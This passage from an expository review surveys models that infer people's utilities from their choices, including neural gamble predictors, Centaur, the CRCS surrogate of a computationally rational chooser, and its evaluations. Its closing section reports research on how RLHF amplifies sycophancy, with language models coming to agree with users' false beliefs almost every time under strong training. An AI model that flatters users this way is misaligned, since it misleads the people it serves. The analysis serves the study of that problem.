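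### Networks trained on choices between gambles

The largest datasets of real choices come from experiments in which researchers did not know people's utilities, and most models trained on them are built only to predict choices. Much of this work uses gambles because researchers can generate thousands of them by varying the payoffs and probabilities.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem that datasets of human choices were too small for neural networks. They pretrained a network to imitate BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's expected value with four tendencies, such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. They then adjusted the network slightly to fit real choices. In predicting what share of people would choose each gamble in a 2015 competition with 90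 problems, a network trained only on the human data had a typical error of 27 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0739), compared with 10 points for BEAST and 7 for the pretrained network.

They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. When a network trained on only 1% of the training problems (about 100), pretraining reduced its mean squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the training problems, the two errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945, so the psychological theory then made almost no difference to accuracy.

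Nobody can read a utility out of these networks, because they take payoffs and probabilities and return the share of people who pick each gamble, without an intermediate number for how much anyone wants it. Each share is also an average over about 16 people. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less interpretable than psychological theories, and that prediction is only one use for a model of human decisions. They suggest that the pretrained weights might contain a general value function for gambles, but they did not test this.

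In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to bring the theory back. They let neural networks work out the shape of the functions in existing theories. One of these was *prospect theory*, which gives a gamble the value

V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

where x is a possible payoff and p its probability. The function v gives the subjective value of the payoff, and π gives the weight that the person puts on its probability. An analyst can plot both functions after fitting them, so this model does have a utility to read out. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, report that the neural version of prospect theory had a mean squared error of 0.0204, a typical error of 14 percentage points. The best model, called Mixture of Theories, had an error of 0.0113, or 11 points. It combines several versions of v and π and lets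 the pair of gambles determine how much each version counts. This improves the predictions, but the same sum of money can then have a different value in different problems.

Even a single curve for v can be interpreted in two ways that fit the data equally well. Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100, and prospect theory explains this by making v steeper for losses than for gains. If v is the person's utility, an assistant should keep avoiding such gambles for them. Someone who regards this aversion to losses as a bias would want the assistant to correct for it.

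Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model on the same dataset, using descriptions of the gambles in words. They compared three training methods, whose errors were all between 0.0144 and 0.0155 and did not differ significantly. In one method, the model wrote out its reasoning before each prediction, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for accurate predictions. The reasoning it learned to write often mentioned risk aversion and other psychological factors. When they trained it instead on choices from a simulated chooser who always maximised expected value, the reasoning changed to match that rule. The written reasoning makes the predictions easier to interpret, but a remark that people like certainty doesn't show how much they like it, or whether they would endorse that liking on reflection.

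### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) extended this approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general in *Centaur*. Their model, also called Centaur, is a language model further trained on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from experiments with about 60,000 people. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response. The training scores the model only on how well it predicts the responses, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the instructions. According to Zhu and colleagues, Centaur predicts behaviour better than cognitive models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a later evaluation by some of Centaur's developers, found that the extra training also improved predictions on tasks outside its training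 data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

Critics dispute whether this makes Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism that could explain the choices. The same training would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines one experiment, the *two-step task*, in detail. Each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Some participants repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward, while others consider where each first choice usually leads. Centaur's simulated choices show about the same mix of these strategies as people's, and its average negative log-likelihood in predicting people's choices is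 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. But nothing in Centaur explicitly evaluates a first choice by where it leads, so its match with human behaviour doesn't show that it chooses the way people do.

Accurate prediction isn't enough for an analyst who wants to infer utilities from Centaur. The model takes in text and returns the probabilities of responses. It has no separate input for what a person wants, so once the model is fixed, there are no candidate utilities to search over. *Not Even Wrong* anticipates the reply that a model which predicts this well can do without mechanisms, and that reply has some force if the aim is to forecast how people will respond in a new experiment.

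An analyst might get around this by describing the person's wants in the prompt. One prompt could describe someone who cares mostly about safety, and another someone who cares mostly about money. The probability that the language model assigns to the observed choice under each description could then serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The inference would depend on what the model has learned about how people act on their wants.

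### What language models assume about people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested several language models from 2024 on 9,831 problems from choices13k. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people had chosen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

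Liu and colleagues also had the models infer preferences from 47 choices between bags of candy or electric shocks. Jern and colleagues had earlier asked students to rank the same choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' ranking for candy and 0.87 for shocks. So the models interpret choices much as people do, and people also tend to treat others as more rational than they are.

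An observer whose choice model overstates how rational people are will tend to mistake their errors for preferences. Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble that pays $25 with probability 90% and $92 with probability 10%. The gamble pays $31.70 on average, and its worst outcome is only $2 below the certain payment. Someone may turn it down because they misjudge what a 10% chance is worth. An observer who thinks people nearly always maximise what they value would instead infer a very strong dislike of risk, and might steer this person away from good investments.

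Later studies are more mixed on how language models choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate experiments on ordering stock and forecasting demand. The models reproduced the direction of people's errors but came closer to the optimal decision on average. However, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often respond rationally in tasks about beliefs. These studies mostly measure what a model chooses when it acts as the decision-maker, which can differ from what it predicts a person would do.

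In 2026, Binz and colleagues directly tested how well language models predict people, using 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. In almost every comparison, the further training made the model worse at predicting people. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. But across four generations of the Qwen models, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even as the base models improved. One possible reason is that base models pick up human shortcuts and errors from ordinary text, and training for correct answers removes them. An analyst who needs a choice model may therefore do better with a base model, or a model trained on human behaviour such as Centaur, than with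 the assistant that will use the results.

Binz and colleagues added details about the person to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, but these had almost no effect on predictions of individual responses (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations). This is discouraging for building an assistant that learns how a particular user chooses.

A language model can also make human-like choices for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. They started from a simple formula:

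value = a × quality − b × price

Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people who think of a purchase as a treat give more weight to quality and less to price, which makes them more likely to buy the premium version. As the theory predicts, the models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade as when it suggested a routine purchase. The researchers then varied prices and qualities to estimate the weights in ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both of the expected changes in weight, and 12% showed the opposite of both.

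The difference matters for inferring utilities. Suppose a and b are both 1, and the premium jam is 2 units better and costs 2 units more, so the two jams have equal value. If thinking of the jam as a treat raises a to 1.5, the premium jam leads by 1. A fixed bonus of 1 for anything labelled premium would give the same lead and the same choices between these jams. But if the quality gap rises to 4 at the same prices, the lead is 4 with the higher weight and 3 with the bonus. A choice model that has learned the wrong rule could therefore fit the first pair perfectly and still misjudge how much the shopper cares about quality. The claims about people in this comparison come from theory and earlier studies, because Sun and colleagues did not run the same trials with people.

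### Learning the noise along with the utilities

Other researchers keep a utility in the model and learn only part of the choice rule from data. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) start from a random utility model and estimate the shape of the noise from users' choices, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes Gumbel noise.

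An analyst can learn the choice model from data because different kinds of noise change the options' shares differently when a new option joins the menu. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the Bradley–Terry model with the *exponomial* model, whose noise has a long tail on the low side. In their example, both models give A 88.1% and B 11.9% when these are the only options. When C is added, both give it 24.5%, but B's share falls to 9.0% under Bradley–Terry and to 5.3% under the exponomial model. Given enough choices from overlapping menus, an analyst can tell which pattern people follow. Krause and Oosterhuis build the noise distribution from a weighted average of S-shaped curves (five in their experiments). They adjust the curves and the utilities together to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

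They tested this on simulated users who each made at most 500 choices from menus of four items. When the true noise was Gumbel, the exponomial model predicted 47.5% of choices correctly, almost the same as the 47.7% for the correct model. But its choice probabilities over the whole set of test items were much further from the true ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 7.95, compared with 0.03 for the correct model and 0.09 for the model that learned the noise. In a third setting, where neither standard model was correct, the model that learned the noise had a divergence of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for the exponomial model and 1.11 for Bradley–Terry.

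The wrong models still ranked the items almost perfectly, so the error might not affect a system that only needs to know which item a user likes best. The rankings became less accurate when some items always appeared beside popular rivals. In one simulated world, appearing beside popular items instead of unpopular ones shifted an item by an average of 6.4 places in the Bradley–Terry ranking, although users liked it just as much. With learned noise, the average shift was 1.6 places.

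The utilities are easy to read out of this model, but it corrects only for the shape of random error. Like other random utility models, it can't reproduce the decoy effect in the London trips example, so the effect would have to show up in the estimated utilities instead. Krause and Oosterhuis have so far tested the model only on simulated choices.

### A separate score for each feature

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, wanted a model that would show how a person reaches a decision as well as predict it. They began with axioms for choices between two options. The order of the options should make no difference. The probability of choosing A over C should follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, if those two probabilities are both 75%,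 the probability of choosing A over C is 90%. The effect of changing two features should also follow from the effects of changing each alone.

Cousins and colleagues prove that these axioms, with a technical condition, lead to a choice rule of the form

P(A) = σ( Σ [h_f(A) − h_f(B)] )

The sum runs over the features f. Each curve h_f turns the value of one feature into a score, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model. Data determine the curves, which can be straight lines, steps or anything in between. A weaker version of the last axiom lets one feature affect how the person scores the others.

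In two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, people chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The model predicted 90% of the choices correctly in both studies. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, was 90% and 89% accurate, so the new model added little accuracy. On simulated decision-makers who followed rules of thumb, the new model was 89% accurate, compared with 85% for logistic regression. It also recovered the rules, such as giving an extra point to patients who had waited more than six years.

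For one real participant, the curve for the number of dependents rose steeply from zero to one and much less from one to two. The participant also seemed to consider the years of life gained from a transplant only for patients with no dependents. A logistic regression showed neither pattern and predicted slightly fewer of this person's choices correctly (76% compared with 78%).

The axioms exclude some biases from the start. A participant who favours whichever patient appears first violates the rule about order, and the model could not fit the tenant whose choices between three flats were circular. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe the process people would like to follow without constraints, and they leave open whether an AI system should match that ideal or the way people really decide.

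The learned curves raise the same question. The participant who hardly distinguished between one dependent and two may believe that a second dependent adds little to a patient's claim. But the same curve would result if they had reduced the number to "any or none" to make a long series of comparisons easier, in which case they might want an AI system to count every dependent.

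## A neural stand-in for a cognitive model of choice

De Peuter and colleagues combined a psychological theory of choice with neural networks. The theory explains how the other options on a menu change what a person picks, and the networks approximate the theory quickly enough for an observer to use it to infer the person's utilities. The method assumes that people have stable utilities, although many psychologists have taken these context effects as proof that they don't.

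### Whether people have stable preferences

In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) respond to a long-standing objection that people switch between two options when a decoy is added. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson argued in 1993 that such switches contradict the theory that people assign each option a value and choose the highest. Simonson wrote in 2014 that choices which depend on framing demonstrate "the absence of stable preferences". In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) jokingly name the choice of "cake or death", from a comedy sketch, as one of the last safe havens for rational choice theory. If these critics are right, people have no stable utilities for an observer to infer from their ordinary choices.

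Howes and colleagues reply that a person with stable utilities would also switch if they couldn't calculate those utilities exactly. Take three options, A, B and D, and a person who knows nothing about them. B is as likely to be better than A as the other way round. Now the person notices that B is better than D. Of the six possible orders, three put B above D:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B beats A in two of the three, so the probability that B is better than A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If each utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, B's expected utility has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, while A's is still 0.5. The person who switches to B has learned something about B, but what they want hasn't changed.

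This argument assumes that all the options are samples from a common environment, as *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* makes explicit. A café that adds a worse cake on purpose violates that assumption. It could find a worse cake to put beside any cake, so being better than the added cake is no evidence of quality. A customer who switches because of the added cake has made a mistake, even if the habit of switching helps elsewhere. But the mistake is about how good the cake is, and an observer who models this mistake can still look for a stable utility behind the choice.

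The general approach, called *computational rationality*, assumes that people choose as well as they can, given the limits of their perception, memory and calculation. The planning budgets of Jacob and colleagues follow the same idea.

Howes and colleagues tested their model on a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. In one question, people chose among three gambles. Two were an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth almost the same on average. The third was a decoy. In one version it was a 78% chance of $10, which has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first gamble. In the other it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects. In about 20% of such pairs of questions, people switched between the two main gambles, choosing the one that beat the decoy each time. The fitted model matched Wedell's results with a typical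 error of 1.2 percentage points. It also correctly showed no effect for a decoy that was inferior to both of the other gambles. When fitted only to switches in the opposite direction, the model still predicted the decoy effects but overestimated their size.

The model has more trouble with *phantom decoys*, attractive options that nobody can choose. In one study, a phantom increased the popularity of the option it resembled if people knew beforehand that the phantom was unavailable, but reduced it if they found out only after trying to choose the phantom. The model can't distinguish these two situations.

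Even a perfect fit would show only that context effects are compatible with stable utilities. Howes and colleagues acknowledge that a person could show the same reversals without maximising anything, because many rough ways of combining estimates with comparisons produce them. An observer who uses the model is therefore assuming that utilities are stable.

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, prefer the term "choice reversal" to the usual "preference reversal" because it describes what people do without assuming what they want. They repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 students, then turned the gambles into rescue plans after a natural disaster and found a nearly identical pattern. The size of the effect varied in other ethical dilemmas, some with non-numerical attributes, partly because people ranked the attributes differently. A decoy only works on someone who considers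 it worse than another option, so whether an option is a decoy depends on the preferences the observer is trying to infer.

### A person with noisy perceptions

De Peuter and colleagues, including Howes, adapted Howes's model so that an observer could use it to infer unknown utilities. Let f(x, w) be the true utility of option x, where w is the list of weights the person gives to its attributes. The person can't perceive this utility exactly, but has two imperfect sources of information about it.

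One is a rough estimate of each option's utility:

ũ(i) = f(x(i), w) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The other is a set of comparisons, õ. For each attribute and each pair of options, the person notes whether the first option is higher, lower or about the same. Differences smaller than the attribute's tolerance τ count as "about the same". With probability ε, the person notes one of the three answers at random.

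The person combines both sources by Bayes' rule, along with their knowledge of what such options are usually like, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

choice = the option i with the largest E[u(i) given ũ, õ, w, θ]

Here θ stands for the noise parameters σ, ε and the tolerances.

A small example shows how a decoy can change the choice. Suppose that utilities usually have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that σ is also 1. The prior and the rough estimate are then equally reliable, so the person's best guess is halfway between them. The person also notices, correctly, that B beats D on every attribute. Leaving out the comparisons with A to keep the arithmetic short, the expected utilities are:

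| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Expected utility from the estimate alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected utility after comparing B with D | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.27 |

The comparison makes the person choose B instead of A. With σ at 0.1, the same comparison would raise B's expected utility by only about 0.01, and the person would still choose A. Context effects therefore grow with the noise in a person's estimates, and Howes and colleagues found no reversals when that noise was zero.

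A person with very noisy estimates relies mainly on the comparisons. This resembles *tallying*, a rule of thumb that Cousins and colleagues mention in their work on kidney allocation. People who tally count how many features favour each patient.

### Two networks in place of two integrals

An observer sees the menu and the choice but not the person's perceptions. To find the probability of a choice, the observer has to average over all the perceptions that the person might have had:

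P(y given x, w, θ) = ∫∫ P(y given ũ, õ, w, θ) × P(ũ given x, w, θ) × P(õ given x, θ) dũ dõ

This integral contains a second one. To know which option the person would choose after a particular set of perceptions, the observer needs each option's expected utility, which is an average over every menu that could have produced those perceptions.

Neither integral has a practical exact solution. Howes and colleagues approximated the expected utilities by simulating between one billion and 50 billion random menus. A billion took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, so 50 billion would take about 17 hours. An observer inferring w and θ would have to repeat the calculation for every candidate pair of values. Larger menus make the problem much worse. Comparing three gambles on two attributes takes six comparisons, each with three possible results, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Comparing six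 cars on 21 attributes takes 315 comparisons, which gives about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations.

De Peuter and colleagues replaced each integral with a *surrogate*, a neural network trained to imitate a model that is too slow to compute directly. The first network, û, takes the perceptions and predicts the expected utilities. To make a training example, a computer draws random weights, noise parameters and a menu, calculates the true utilities u, and adds noise to simulate what a person would perceive. The loss is

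L(û) = the average of ‖û(ũ, õ, w, θ) − u‖²

The network receives the perceptions but not the menu. Since many menus could lead to the same perceptions, it can't predict the true utilities exactly. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the utilities that are possible given those perceptions, which is the expected utility that the person needs.

The second network, q̂, takes the menu itself and predicts the probability of each choice. Its loss is

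L(q̂) = the average of −ln q̂(y* given x, w, θ)

where y* is the option that û ranks highest for one simulated set of perceptions. The same menu produces different perceptions each time, and so different choices. The network minimises its loss by giving each option the probability with which it comes out on top. De Peuter and colleagues call this second network CRCS, for "computationally rational choice surrogate".

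Training needs no human choices, because the theory supplies all the examples. People's choices come in at the next step, when the observer holds the network fixed and applies Bayes' rule:

P(w, θ given choices) ∝ P(w) × P(θ) × the product of q̂(y given x, w, θ) over all the choices

The observer infers the weights and the noise parameters together. If someone picks the option that beats a decoy, they may want it a lot, or they may have poor estimates and be relying on the comparison. Choices from other menus can help distinguish these explanations. As with β, choices can't determine the unit of utility, so De Peuter and colleagues set the length of the weight vector to 1.

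For menus of three gambles, û ranked the options in the same order as Howes and colleagues' simulation in 92% of cases. The choice network reproduced the original range of reversal rates, but it responded less strongly to changes in σ. The results for CRCS therefore apply to an approximation of the theory.

The theory also leaves out some context effects. It includes no way for one attribute to change how much another matters, which is what Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit describes. De Peuter and colleagues therefore made a second version, LC-CRCS, which adjusts the weights before passing them to the network:

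P(y) = q̂(y given x, w + A·x_C, θ)

As in the linear context logit, x_C is the average of the attributes on the menu and A is a matrix that the observer estimates from human choices. The choice network stays the same. The observer can fit A by gradient descent because the network is differentiable.

### How well the models predict choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared five models on four sets of human choices. In the hotel data, each person chose once among three hotels, described by price and rating. The menus were designed to produce three context effects: the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect; the compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes a middle one more popular; and the similarity effect, in which an option loses choices to a close copy. The district data are the compactness judgements that Bower and Balzano also used, and the car data are choices among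 six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars.

In the property data, people ranked three properties by comparing the rent with what they had earlier said each property was worth to them. De Peuter and colleagues treated the top-ranked property as the choice. Each person answered hundreds of questions, so the researchers could fit the models to each person separately. For the other three datasets, they fitted one set of weights to everyone.

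These are the total negative log-likelihoods on choices held back from fitting, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

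LC-CRCS did significantly better than all three older models on hotels, districts and properties, but the gains were modest. On hotels, the average negative log-likelihood per choice fell from 0.944 under Bradley–Terry to 0.882. The typical probability given to the chosen hotel therefore rose from 39% to 41%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The linear context logit performed best on cars, with a statistically significant lead over LC-CRCS but not over plain CRCS. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that û had too few menus to learn from. In the other tasks they could generate as many new menus as they needed, for example from a list of 200 hotels or 21,778 districts. But the cars' attributes depended on the chooser, since price was relative to the person's income, and the researchers didn't have enough information to generate realistic new menus, so they had to train on those from the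 original study.

This matters beyond the car data because the theory's simulated person uses knowledge of what menus are usually like. De Peuter and colleagues call the distribution of menus by far the most important assumption in training. If the distribution leaves out menus that could have caused a person's perceptions, û learns the wrong expected utilities, and the observer may then attribute the resulting errors to the person's wants.

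### Agreement with separate rankings

De Peuter and colleagues also checked the inferred utilities against rankings made by people. In the study of districts, small groups of people had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. The researchers inferred weights from the paired choices, used them to rank the same districts, and compared the two rankings by *Kendall's tau*. This is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

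The first attempt failed for the three most flexible models, whose tau was negative. De Peuter and colleagues then added *regularisation*, a penalty for parameter values that they considered implausible:

| Model | Tau without penalty | Tau with penalty | Pairs in the same order, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.162 | not used | 58% |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.217 | not used | 61% |
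| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.286 | 64% |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.622 | 81% |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.525 | 76% |

With the penalty, CRCS and LC-CRCS agreed with the rankings far better than the other models. The improvement over Bradley–Terry is much larger than one would expect from the difference in predictive accuracy, and it is the study's most direct evidence that modelling how people perceive a menu can improve an estimate of what they think.

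The model that predicted choices best did not give the best utilities. LC-CRCS predicted the paired choices better than CRCS but had a lower tau, although that difference was not significant. The linear context logit also predicted choices better than CRCS, but its tau was less than half that of CRCS. The contrast was stronger in the versions without a penalty. All three flexible models predicted unseen choices better than Bradley–Terry, but their inferred utilities agreed less well with the rankings, which an analyst could not have detected from the choices alone.

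De Peuter and colleagues think the problem was disagreement among the participants, who had been told to use their own judgement about what makes a district compact. A model with one set of weights for everyone can't represent that disagreement, so a flexible model may fit it as a context effect and distort the weights. The penalty for CRCS pushed ε towards zero and held σ close to 25, so the model treated the disagreement as random noise. For the linear context logit, the penalty kept the entries of A small. A better solution, which De Peuter and colleagues leave for future work, would give each participant their own weights and infer how these vary across the group.

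The tau of 0.622 therefore depends on the researchers' judgement about which departures from the model are noise. They based that judgement partly on the test data, since they tuned the penalties on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the test. The σ of 25 is also far above the values used to train the networks for this task, which would rarely have exceeded 5, so the networks may not have imitated the theory well at that level of noise.

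Six rankings are a small test in any case. De Peuter and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used can't give a value below about 0.016 with six pairs. They ran each inference 25 times from different starting points and presumably counted the runs as separate evidence. Repeated runs show that the result doesn't depend on the starting point, but they add no information about how the method would do on a seventh set of districts.

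### Learning from 25 answers

An assistant rarely has thousands of answers from one user, so De Peuter and colleagues also tested how quickly each model could learn. They used recorded answers from 75 people in the property study, who had each answered 530 to 1,060 questions. At each step, a program picked the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about w and θ, looked up the person's recorded answer, and updated its estimates. After each of 25 questions, the researchers measured the average probability that the model assigned to the person's remaining answers.

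CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted those answers significantly better than the other models from the first question onwards. The linear context logit had come close to them when trained on all the data, but it did much worse here. The logit has to learn every context effect from the person's answers, whereas CRCS starts with several built in. LC-CRCS did slightly better than CRCS even with few answers, so the extra matrix did not slow its learning.

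The experiment used real answers, which makes it more convincing than a simulation, but the score again measured prediction. The property task allowed a more direct test, because participants were told that a property's value was its worth to them minus its rent. An analyst could therefore check whether the inferred weights on worth and rent were equal and opposite. De Peuter and colleagues report how uncertain each model remained about the weights, but not whether the weights matched this definition.

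Choosing the questions was also slow. Bradley–Terry took about 8 seconds to process all 25 questions for one person. On two processor cores, CRCS took 20 hours (about 48 minutes per question) and LC-CRCS took 40 hours (about 96 minutes per question). Much of the computation went into tracking up to five million combinations of weights and noise parameters. The surrogates make the theory fast enough for research, but a live assistant would need a faster way to choose its questions.

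### Simulated designers and chemists

The last experiments tested whether inferred utilities could help someone with a real task. In each, a simulated user had hidden weights, and the program asked the user which of several designs they preferred, then recommended one. The researchers measured the user's regret from following the recommendation.

The first task was to design the front of a car for a crash. Each design consisted of five numbers for the thickness of the metal parts, and the user cared about three objectives. Utility depended on whichever objective was furthest from its ideal value after weighting. The second task was to design a drainage network, and utility was a weighted sum of six objectives. For each question, the program generated 1,000 menus of three designs and showed the most informative one. Across 300 simulated users in each task, regret fell quickly and the recommendations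 were good after about ten questions.

The third task was *retrosynthesis*, which means working backwards from a molecule to a series of reactions, or route, that would produce it. Chemists differ in how much they care about qualities of a route such as the cost of its ingredients and how reliably its reactions work. AiZynthFinder, an open-source planning program, scores every route by the same fixed formula. De Peuter and colleagues modified it to use each simulated chemist's inferred weights instead, and tested it on 100 molecules for each of 100 simulated chemists. The best of the modified program's top suggestions had a higher true utility than the best of the original's, however many suggestions the chemist looked at. The modified program solved slightly fewer routes on average, 42.8 compared with 45.6.

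These results give little evidence about whether CRCS is a good model of people, because CRCS also generated the simulated users' choices. The observer's choice model was therefore exactly right, which it never would be for a real designer. The experiments show that the inference can recover weights and noise parameters under that condition, and that a few questions are enough. They don't show that CRCS does better than a simpler model such as Bradley–Terry, which the researchers didn't try on these tasks. The comparison with AiZynthFinder doesn't show this either, because the original program had no information about the chemist's preferences, and almost any reasonable method of learning them might have beaten it.

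Real users could also differ from the simulated ones in ways that CRCS can't represent. For example, a chemist might always favour familiar reactions, which CRCS could probably account for only through the weights.

### Varying menus, faulty memory and written answers

CRCS works only on menus of a fixed size. A network trained on three hotels can't interpret a choice among four, and each new task needs its own networks and its own supply of realistic menus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, avoid the first problem by setting a maximum size and filling empty places with dummy options that have no chance of being chosen. Their network learns context effects from data without a psychological theory, and splits each option's utility into parts:

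u(i on this menu) = base utility of i + the effect of each other option + the effect of each pair of other options + …

A decoy effect appears as a positive effect of the decoy on the option that beats it, and a compromise effect appears as a positive joint effect of two extreme options on the one between them. The analyst can decide how many of these layers to allow, which makes the model easier to interpret than most neural networks. The model predicted choices in real and simulated data at least as well as the best earlier models.

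However, the base utility may not be what the person wants. As with the bonus for the London trip, choices alone can't show how much of an option's appeal comes from the rest of the menu. The theory behind CRCS reduces this ambiguity by specifying how context effects arise, but CRCS's utilities are misleading if the theory is wrong.

Computational rationality can also explain mistakes in sequences of actions. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on false beliefs because their memories fade, such as someone who misremembers where they last used their phone and looks for it in odd places. In the paper's test, a simulated user sees an object and must remember it to choose the matching end of a T-shaped maze. An observer estimates how fast the user forgets and what the user currently believes. Without a model of memory, it might conclude that a user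 who turns the wrong way wanted to go there. The observer found the correct rate of forgetting in fewer than 100 steps, but it knew the user's goal and the kind of memory failure from the start, so the experiment did not test whether an observer could infer goals and forgetting together. The users were again simulated from the model that the observer assumed.

More recent work suggests that a psychological theory can compete with neural networks on a much larger scale. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) combines a few established principles of memory and learning in one model and fits it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. The model predicted choices better than black-box models did, and its simulations reproduced 75% of the effects the original researchers reported. This weakens the case for giving up theory for accuracy, but it doesn't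 settle whether the model would be a good basis for inferring utilities.

Nobody has yet shown that CRCS works for the comparisons used to train language models. De Peuter and colleagues point out that it would apply directly if someone described each answer by a list of features, such as accuracy and length. But the theory assumes that a person can perceive each option's attributes, with some noise, while a rater has to read and interpret two answers before comparing them. A rater may prefer a long answer because they missed an error in it. De Peuter and colleagues suggest extending the theory to cover reading and interpretation.

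## Using a choice model to train a reward model

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn raters' comparisons into scores and then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. A bias in the comparisons carries over into the scores and then into the language model's answers, and the training can make it much larger.

### From a biased label to a biased model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this process for *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a user says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems more supportive or because they share the misconception.

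Over many such labels, the reward model's average loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance that raters will choose the agreeing answer, which requires scoring that answer ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than the correction. The reward model then accurately predicts the raters' choices, including the effect of their bias.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. In the ideal solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(t × score) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here t sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model agreed with the user 30% of the time, the effect would be:

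| t | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 58 | 96% |

Only 60% of raters' choices favoured agreement, but a strongly trained model agrees almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(t × score) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. When t is small, meaning training is light, comparing the average scores is enough, but counting which answer usually wins is not. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine corrections, but only 1% with a much better tenth. If the model is equally likely to produce each correction, the agreeing answer's average lead in score is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. Light training would therefore reduce agreement, even though raters favoured the agreeing answer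 in nine of the ten pairs.

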